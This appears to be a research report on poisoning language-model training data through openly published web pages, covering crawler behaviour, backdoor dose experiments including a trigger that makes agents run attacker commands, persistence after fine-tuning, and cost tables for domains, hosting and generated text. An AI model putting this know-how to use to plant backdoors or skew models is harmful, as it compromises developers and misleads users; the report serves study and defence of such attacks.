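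An open publisher who wants to be crawled will not refuse any crawler, so whether crawlers obey refusals matters mainly because it affects what else is in the data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the top million websites fully refused GPTBot in August and September 2025, 9.1% refused ClaudeBot and 8.9% refused Google-Extended. Some newspapers with licensing deals, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, refused other AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's. OpenAI may therefore have reputable reporting that no longer appears in new Common Crawl archives, and this reporting would dilute an attempt to change its models' output about the news.

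### How this route compares with Common Crawl

The table sets the two routes side by side, using the 2022 limits and other details of Common Crawl's process from earlier sections.

| | Common Crawl | Laboratory crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Links in earlier crawls, a side crawl from known homepages, sitemaps | Links, sitemaps and seed lists for Bytespider; mostly undocumented for the others |
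| Frequency | About once a month | Continuous, with thousands of visits a day on some sites |
| Depth per site | At most 1,000 addresses per crawl for a new domain | No published limit |
| JavaScript | Not run | Undocumented by most operators |
| robots.txt | Obeyed | Obeyed by most training crawlers; disputed for Bytespider |
| Record of captures | Public index | None; the owner has only the site's own logs |
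| Filtering | Chosen by each corpus builder, often published | Private |

Silvers's experiment shows how many pages the laboratories' crawlers can fetch from a single site. In five months, GPTBot made 151 million requests to his site, ClaudeBot 63 million, Amazonbot 42 million and Meta-ExternalAgent 33 million. GPTBot's total is about 30 million a month, close to the 35 million addresses per crawl that Common Crawl allowed its highest-ranked domains in 2022. Nearly every request was for a different address. The site could generate a new page for almost any address a crawler asked for, so these totals don't indicate how much traffic an ordinary site would receive. But they show that OpenAI had no effective limit on how many pages GPTBot could fetch from this domain.

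Silvers measured only requests for the pages, not whether any of their text entered a training corpus. A laboratory's deduplication could well remove that text, because the pages were assembled from lists of stock content.

It is also hard to judge from a crawler's requests for robots.txt whether it obeys the file. In the logs, GPTBot requested robots.txt five times in five months, while OAI-SearchBot requested it almost 195,000 times. OpenAI may share one copy between the two crawlers. If so, anyone who looked only at GPTBot's requests would wrongly conclude that it rarely checked the rules.

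Search Engine Journal's logs show AI crawlers returning to an established site every day, which suggests that a laboratory could collect a new page there within days, while Common Crawl might take a month or more. The test with two new websites doesn't establish that the laboratories find new sites first, because CCBot also visited without being asked. Both sites had links from the researchers' personal pages, and Bytespider also finds pages through links, so crawlers may not find a domain that nothing links to.

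OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon do not say in their crawler documentation whether their crawlers run JavaScript. The hosting company Vercel reported in December 2024 that GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and Bytespider did not, whereas Googlebot did. If that still holds, most laboratory crawls, like Common Crawl, lack text that appears only after a script runs.

### What the laboratories disclose about their web data

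Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models is one of the more detailed accounts from a large company, though it is now old. According to the paper, much of the training text came from the web. Meta removed domains it had ranked as harmful under its own safety guidelines, extracted text with its own HTML parser and kept only the newest version of the page at each address. It then removed repeated documents and lines and used classifiers to pick out good pages. The paper doesn't list the removed domains or name the crawler that collected the pages.

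Because the newest version of a page replaces earlier ones, a publisher could poison an innocent page, or clean up a poisoned one, before Meta assembled the corpus.

Meta disclosed its crawler Meta-ExternalAgent only by updating a page for developers in late July 2024, as Fortune (2024) found from the page's version history. A spokesperson told Fortune that Meta trains its models on "content that is publicly available online".

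More recent disclosures give less detail. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's training and safety tests, Anthropic says that it runs a general-purpose crawler, follows robots.txt and does not access pages behind a login. The card lists public web data as one of several sources, including data bought from other companies and text generated by models, but gives no proportions. Without them, an outsider can't even roughly estimate the sampled share, the last term in the formula for expected poisoned documents.

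### What a private crawl changes for an open publisher

A second route raises the chance that someone collects a page at all. Suppose Common Crawl stores a page with probability 0.2 and a laboratory's crawler fetches it with probability 0.3. If the two events were independent, the chance that at least one happened would be

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.44

Both crawlers probably favour well-linked pages, so they tend to collect the same ones, and the true figure would lie between 0.30 and 0.44. The gain also depends on the laboratory training on both sources, because Common Crawl's copy makes no difference if the laboratory uses only its own crawl.

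The laboratories' crawlers collect more pages, which helps a publisher with many pages more than one with few. GPTBot may take far more pages from a new domain than Common Crawl's limit allows, so a publisher would not need to spread the pages over as many domains.

But a laboratory can discard most of what its crawler fetches. It could score domains by age, links, past spam or how closely their text resembles that of known content farms, and nobody outside would know the scores. It could also limit the number of pages it keeps from each domain. If GPTBot fetched 10,000 pages from a site and OpenAI kept at most 100 from any domain, the publisher would get no more pages into the corpus than someone with a 100-page site. Google has spent decades ranking websites for search, so it would be particularly well placed to score domains, although it has not published how it weights them for Gemini.

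The publisher also gets almost no feedback, because no released data shows which pages the laboratory kept. Even the server's log may not show that a page was collected, since the laboratory may have taken the text from a copy on another site or used a crawler that identified itself as a browser.

The publisher can learn more by asking the finished model, with web search turned off, about an invented detail that appears only on the site. A correct answer would be good evidence that the page, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but a wrong answer would prove little, because models often can't reproduce details that appeared only once or twice in training. The publisher may also have to wait many months for a model trained after the crawl.

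These obstacles make private crawls harder both to exploit on purpose and to audit. Researchers can't count the spam or propaganda pages in a closed model's training data the way Zhang and colleagues counted the tarpit pages in FineWeb. A laboratory could make such counts possible without releasing its corpus by letting site owners look up whether a given address was in the training data. The crawler documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon describes no such tool.

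## How many poisoned documents the training experiments needed

Because researchers mix the poison into the training data themselves, their experiments count documents that have already reached the training run.

Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, and planted backdoors in models with up to 7 billion parameters. An attack that needs a fixed share gets harder as corpora grow. For a corpus the size of FineWeb, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, far more than an ordinary publisher could place.

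### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of documents matters instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal, which is a common estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount, so the shortest run used 6 billion tokens. They tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in each setup, with three random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

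The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because a user whose prompt contains the trigger gets no usable answer. The team chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after a model has learned to follow instructions.

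Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where *n* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability that a language model gives to token *i*. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1/300, as might happen with random text, it is 300. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text was noticeably worse.

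With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. It also took hold at a similar stage of training, after each model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents. The 500-document runs matched each other even more closely. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and the team tested no number in between.

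The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that dose with what an attacker would need if 0.1% of the tokens were necessary. (The middle columns and two of the shares are calculated from the figures in the paper.)

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | Documents at 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
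| 600 million | 12 billion | 12 million | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 40 million | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 140 million | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 260 million | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Under the fixed-share rule, poisoning the largest model would take about 620 times as much poison as the experiment needed. One person with a website could publish a few hundred pages, which would be enough if none were lost to crawling and filtering, but producing 620 times as many would take a publishing operation.

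### Why the number stays flat

Souly and colleagues note that a larger model trains on more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but also needs fewer examples to learn something. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate these effects, because they change the amount of clean text but not the size of the model. The attack worked about equally well in those runs too, so dilution seems to be weak.

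*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) offers some support for the other half of the explanation. It compared fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. The evidence is thin because the study ran the larger model only one to four times at each dose.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model had written the lists in response to requests from a user called Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from other users, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and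 to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest why. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so nothing there shows which of them goes with German, and the model tends to learn to associate it with the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the name or any sign of the German instruction, so the name becomes the better predictor of German.

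The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Most of a web corpus looks nothing like any given poisoned page, so a bigger crawl probably wouldn't help an open publisher in this way. The result still matters to auditors, because suspicious documents can look harmless when tested on their own. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounded them.

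### Changing the mixture

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training from a checkpoint and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This behaviour resembles the "Plumwick Day" example and is subtler than gibberish, because the model has to keep writing sensible text.

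The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much of each batch was poisoned. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each update of its parameters. Attacks at very different poisoning rates had similar success once the model had processed the same number of poisoned texts. The main exception was that each poisoned document had less effect when the poison was densely packed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and packing the poison into fewer batches means fewer such updates. This would rarely matter for web pages, which are likely to be scattered through a corpus.

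They also poisoned checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway, and almost the end. Four batches made up entirely of poison were enough for all three to learn the backdoor well, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. Each batch held 1,024 texts, so this took about 4,100 poisoned texts, some 16 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. Fewer would probably have been enough if the poison had been spread more thinly. The number needed barely changed with the amount of clean data, but it may depend heavily on the behaviour and on how the poison is arranged, which is a reason not to treat 250 as a universal constant.

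In the language-switching test, models rarely switched language without the trigger. A similar phrase also made them switch at first, but after further clean training it stopped working, while the real trigger often still worked. A poisoned model scored almost the same as the original on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern

The count also mattered more than the share when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

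success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. For an 80% success rate, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker about four more examples. The exact values deserve little weight, because the team found that other formulas fit nearly as well. For Pythia's pretraining, the fitted formula did not contain the size of the dataset at all.

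They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Training settings mattered much more than dataset size. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and when the researchers lowered it to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

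*SilentCall* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a harder behaviour, in which an AI agent makes a hidden call to one of its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The result adds to the evidence that more complicated behaviours need more poisoned examples. But the experiment varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it is a much weaker test of dilution than the GPT-3.5 runs.

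These counts apply to people who can reach a developer's fine-tuning data, which someone publishing on the open web normally can't. They are still indirectly relevant to web pages, because a pattern that recurs across different models, behaviours and stages of training is less likely to be an accident of one setup.

### Changing opinions without a trigger

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with their texts favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model preferred completions that favoured the same brand as the planted texts. A clean model did so a little over half the time.

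Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this figure by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. If the share alone decided the effect, these increases should have been about equal. The larger model trained on more text, so the same share contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The table pairs runs that had roughly the same number of poisoned tokens but very different amounts of clean text. (The token counts are calculated from the stated ratio of about 40 training tokens per parameter.)

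| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model and share | Increase | Larger model and share | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 million | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 0.5–0.6 million | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 points | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 5–6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 points |

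Within each pair, the larger model saw about nine or eleven times as much clean text. In three of the four pairs, the two models had similar results, which roughly fits the count result. The last two rows are weak evidence, because the effect levelled off at around 20 points and almost any rule would predict similar results there. The second row shows some dilution, but the test used only 20 questions per pair of rivals, so small differences could be noise.

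These doses were also larger than they look. The 0.3 million tokens amount to about 6,000 texts of roughly 50 tokens each, which the researchers drew from only 40 originals for each pair of rivals. If a publisher put that many copies on their own pages, deduplication would remove many of them.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical claims. The models became more likely to repeat medical errors than clean models, but scored as well on common medical benchmarks. The 0.001% share is about six times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the largest training run by Souly and colleagues.

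An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corrupted text and measured how much their predictions of clean text deteriorated. The damage followed a power law in the share of poisoned tokens:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

where *ε* is the share, and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.5 and *C* stays the same. If a corpus grows 20-fold while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the damage falls by a factor of about 4.5. In this case, a larger corpus does protect the model. A backdoor probably escapes this dilution because its trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the clean text gives the model little reason to unlearn it.

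### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test of the count result so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that made the agents download and run a program chosen by the attacker. Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both this study and the 250-document one, so the new study extends the earlier work more than it independently checks it.

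Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb text, usually 100 billion tokens, with poison mixed in. They then put each model through three further stages on clean data:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
- preference training, in which it learns to favour the safer of two answers
- reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for completing tasks correctly

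The experiments used two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is an odd string of characters that the attacker must later place where the agent will read it. An everyday trigger is a word that occurs naturally on the target's machine, in this case a company's name in a file path.

With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the everyday trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model after all three stages, and the rare trigger worked on 10.5%. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try produced a harmful command. Per try, the everyday trigger worked 50.9% of the time and the rare trigger 1.8%. Counting by prompt makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success, but it overstates how often the rare trigger would work in a single conversation.

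The researchers also used far more than 250 documents, generating about 500,000 for each trigger. When they used fewer, the attack nearly stopped working. The table gives the success rate after the final stage, again with 32 tries per prompt. Every row except the last reports single runs, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Poisoned documents | Model | Training tokens | Rare trigger | Everyday trigger |
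|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | – | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% | – |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% | – |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% | – |
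| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% | – |
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Document counts can mislead because documents differ in length. The documents used by Hu and colleagues averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the amount that Souly and colleagues used. The 2,500-document attack, with about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. It succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, although Souly and colleagues had reliably planted the gibberish backdoor with a similar amount of text.

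The table doesn't clearly show whether the count stays constant for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents, the rare trigger worked far better in the 1.7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller or larger one. That result was also higher than the same model's 4.0% average with ten times as many documents in a larger corpus. Chance may explain much of these differences, since repeated runs at the highest dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% in the 4-billion-parameter model. Settling the question would take several runs at each dose, with corpus size varied separately from the model.

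Hu and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models when the poisoned share of the same 100-billion-token corpus was fixed at 0.1%. Success with the everyday trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This fits the idea that larger models learn from fewer examples, although results for the two smaller models again varied greatly from run to run.

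Ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command worked much better than imitations of a chat in which an assistant ran the command. With the everyday trigger, the imitations reached only 3.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model. A defender who searches a corpus only for chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective prose documents.

### Whether the poison survives later training

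A backdoor planted in pretraining matters to ordinary users only if it survives the fine-tuning and safety training that follow. Souly and colleagues did not give their 72 gibberish models this later training, so the 250-document result describes models that no company would release as they are.

The researchers also tested whether further training could remove the language-switching backdoor. German answers had stood in for harmful behaviour, so the equivalent of safety training was a set of German questions answered in English. About 2,000 of these almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. For the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. These results probably overstate what a developer could achieve, because the training examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer doesn't normally know what that behaviour is.

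Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but Souly and colleagues report nearly the opposite. They state that they have not demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic later training.

The table sets out the main pretraining results.

| Study | Model size | Poison | Behaviour | After later training |
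|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiming Zhang and colleagues | up to 7 billion | 0.1% of the data | Gibberish | Survived |
| Yiming Zhang and colleagues | up to 7 billion | 0.1% of the data | Obeying harmful requests | Mostly did not survive |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | Gibberish | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Several poisoned batches | Switching to German | Fell almost to zero |
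| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Favouring a brand | Fell from 11–19 points to 2–3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | Running a command, everyday trigger | 92.7% success |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | Running a command, rare trigger | 10.5% success |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 250 documents | Running a command | 0.0% success |

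In the two rows for Yiming Zhang and colleagues, all the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones trained on less text per parameter than usual. Their gibberish backdoor survived, which makes it plausible that the 250-document version would too, but they used a much higher dose of poison.

Larger models seem to retain the effects of poisoning better in some experiments and worse in others. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning left about 40% of the brand preference in their smallest model and under 15% in their two largest. Hu and colleagues found the strongest surviving backdoor in their largest model. The trigger may explain the difference, because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations could gradually moderate a general opinion but would never activate a hidden link between a trigger and a command. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) also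 found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, although they had planted theirs by fine-tuning.

Later training can also reveal a backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model used by Hu and colleagues, the everyday trigger worked on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, because the model learned the format of a conversation with an agent only during fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have badly underestimated the backdoor.

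When the poison appears in training also matters. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the switch to German faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Some developers increase the share of carefully chosen sources towards the end of pretraining. Poison from the general web would then appear mostly earlier, and the later, cleaner text might weaken its effect. Hu and colleagues list this as an open question.

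### What the experiments leave open

The largest run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens. FineWeb alone contains 58 times as many, and in a run of that size, 250 documents would make up about 0.000003% of the text. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to expect that a simple backdoor would still need a few hundred documents, or at most a few thousand, in the larger run. That is an extrapolation, and outsiders can't afford to test it. They can, however, study models that contain known poison and come from longer runs than those of Souly and colleagues. Godey and colleagues deliberately put two harmless kinds of poison, including a language switch, into the pretraining data of their French and English models and released the results for this purpose.

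The second gap is that the experiments tested only fairly simple behaviours. In its summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The agent experiments support this caution, since 250 short documents had no effect in them. Even the command-running backdoor is fairly simple, because the model only has to reproduce a fixed command. Nobody has shown that web pages could teach a model to slip a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it writes.

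None of the poisoned documents in these training runs had to get past a crawler or a filter. Souly and colleagues mixed theirs directly into the training data, and Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb after its builders had filtered it. This matters most for the gibberish backdoor, because its documents consist largely of random tokens, which quality classifiers should often reject and which rewriting removes. Natural-sounding text is much more likely to survive, but the experiments that used it needed far more than 250 documents or produced weaker effects.

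Graf and colleagues nevertheless used 250 poisoned documents as the target when they estimated how many comments an attacker would have to post. Their estimate combines the survival rate of one kind of poison, fluent questions and answers, with the number of documents needed for another kind. A sounder estimate would take both numbers from the same kind of text, but the number of documents needed for fluent text is still uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

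## What domains, hosting and text cost

Almost anyone can afford to publish a few thousand web pages openly. A new domain costs about as much as a paperback, a language model can write the text for very little, and some platforms host sites for free. The cost rises if the pages have to be spread over hundreds of domains.

### New domains

Three organisations share the price of a domain. The registry, which runs an ending such as .com, charges the registrar a wholesale fee. The registrar adds its margin and sells the name to the public. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, collects a small fee from the registrar.

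Verisign (2026), the registry for .com and .net, announced that the .com fee would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 a year on 1 November 2026, for both new names and renewals. Its contract allows further increases of up to 7% a year. Domain Name Wire (2026) calculates that the maximum increases would bring the fee to $13.42 by the end of the current contract cycle. Murphy (2026), in *net prices going up*, reports that the .net fee will rise from $10.91 to $12.00 on 1 March 2027.

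ICANN (2026) charges $0.20 per name per year on top of the wholesale fee, so a registrar pays $11.17 for a .com name before its own costs. *ICANN to Increase Fee to $.20 on July 1* (2025), a domain investor's blog post, used $12 as an example of a retail price when the wholesale fee was still $10.26, so $12 to $15 is a reasonable assumption for the retail price now.

The standard .com fee is the same for a first registration and a renewal (ICANN, 2024). Registrars can still sell the first year at a loss to win customers, and registries for some newer endings charge a dollar or two for the first year and much more from the second. These offers suit someone who needs a site only briefly. That might include an open publisher, because captures of the site remain available after the domain expires.

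### Hosting and text

Pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl averaged 180 KiB, so 1,000 pages of that size take up less than 200 MB and fit on the cheapest hosting plans. These plans usually cost a few dollars a month, and one can often serve several domains. Services such as Blogger and GitHub Pages host sites for free, and publishers who accept an address under the platform's domain don't need to buy their own. But they share the platform's URL budget with its other users, and the platform can delete their sites.

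Alber and colleagues, who ran the medical poisoning experiment described in the previous section, generated 2,000 false articles, about a million tokens in all, for $5. They estimated that poisoning the same 0.001% share of the 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Both figures cover only the writing. The second also assumes that the number of articles must grow with the corpus, which the near-constant count result calls into question.

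At $5 per million tokens, generating the 250 gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues would cost $2.10. The roughly 500,000 short documents in the strongest test by Hu and colleagues would cost about $500. Prices differ widely between models, but at ten times this price the 250 documents would cost only $21.

The table estimates costs for three hypothetical publishers. The estimates use pages of 1,680 tokens (the average length in the 250-document study), a retail price of $13 per domain, and one $10-a-month server for all the sites. The second publisher puts 1,000 pages on each domain, the most that Common Crawl's 2022 limits allowed from a new domain in one crawl. The third puts about 62 pages on each domain, the average number that recent crawls have stored.

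| | 1,000 pages, 1 domain | 25,000 pages, 25 domains | 25,000 pages, 400 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (once) | $8 | $210 | $210 |
| Domains (per year) | $13 | $325 | $5,200 |
| Hosting (per year) | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| First year | $141 | $655 | $5,530 |
| Each further year | $133 | $445 | $5,320 |

The third column uses the same amount of text as the second but costs more than eight times as much. An assessor estimating the cost of an attempt should therefore ask how many domains it needs before asking how much text. The totals exclude labor, which could easily exceed all the other costs for someone running 400 sites that are meant to look unrelated.

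### Buying an address that a dataset already lists

The best-known price in this field comes from another way of spending money on domains, described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The study covers ten image datasets whose makers distribute lists of web addresses, usually with a caption for each, and leave users to download the pictures. The makers do this because the images would be expensive to store and may raise copyright or privacy problems.

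Domains lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what later users of the dataset download from it. This is called split-view poisoning. The buyer cannot change the caption, because it is stored in the dataset's list.

Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure in three steps:

1. They looked up every domain in the datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. A domain counted as expired if all four lookups found no record of it.
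2. They checked whether a registrar was offering the expired name for sale, and excluded names that resellers were holding.
3. They added up the cost of the available names, using Google Domains prices from July 2023 and starting with those that hosted the most images per dollar.

For less than $60 a year, roughly the price of five ordinary domains, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in four of the datasets.

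| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

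Older lists generally had more dead domains, but a new one could be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release someone with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of its images by buying dead domains.

The download counts come from a test with real domains. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged who requested the missing images. They answered every request with an error, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have tampered with.

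They also trained an image-recognition model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some images. With 1,000 images replaced per target, the model mislabelled the chosen image for six targets out of ten. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless images as indecent nine times out of ten.

These prices are now out of date. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a user discard any image that has changed. The most popular download tool added an option to check them. But the hashes are optional for LAION-400M, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. Carlini and colleagues also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already used the attack. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

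*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, still gives the $60 figure, just after the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Neither study found that $60 buys a backdoor in a language model, though putting the two numbers together suggests it. Buying a domain whose old pages are in FineWeb doesn't change the dataset, because FineWeb distributes the text itself. The buyer's new pages could enter only through a later crawl, like pages on any other site.

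A split-view attacker has to keep paying for the domains as long as people are downloading the dataset, whereas an open publisher can stop paying once a crawler has captured the pages.

The paper's second attack, called frontrunning, requires no purchase. Some datasets use periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, especially Wikipedia. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot is made, it stays there even after editors remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without editing anything, that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They expected rate limits and bans to keep the real figure well below that. Their estimates were higher for 22 of the other languages they examined.

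An editor controls a page for only minutes or hours but can be nearly certain that a dataset will copy it, which is almost the reverse of an open publisher's position.

### Old links and new domains

Other sites may still link to an expired domain. Common Crawl finds sites through links and uses harmonic centrality to set their page limits, so it could find a re-registered domain sooner than a new one and consider more of its pages. This advantage would fade as other sites removed their dead links.

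Criminals have exploited this kind of leftover trust for years. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research on attackers who tried to steal data or spread malware by taking over the domains of defunct banks or domains that had hosted widely used code.

Verisign processed 11.5 million new .com and .net registrations in the first quarter of 2026, but the total grew by only 2.54 million, which implies that about 9 million names lapsed, or 100,000 a day. Most of them probably had few links pointing to them. Resellers tend to buy the well-linked ones, and Carlini and colleagues left reseller-held names out of their count because buying one is often slow and expensive. A well-linked name is therefore likely to cost more than the $12 or so charged for an unwanted one.

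It is uncertain how much an old domain name helps a site get crawled. The image study did not need to measure this because its datasets already listed the addresses. A fair test would compare how often crawlers capture re-registered and new domains over the same twelve months.

### What a larger budget doesn't buy

A publisher with $5,000 has to wait just as long as one with $50 for the next crawl and for its site to be ranked, and then for someone to build a corpus from the crawl and train a model on it.

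The people who run established sites decide what to link to. Some site owners sell links, but a respected newspaper or university is unlikely to link to an unknown site for a fee. A site that will sell links to anyone may have little standing itself.

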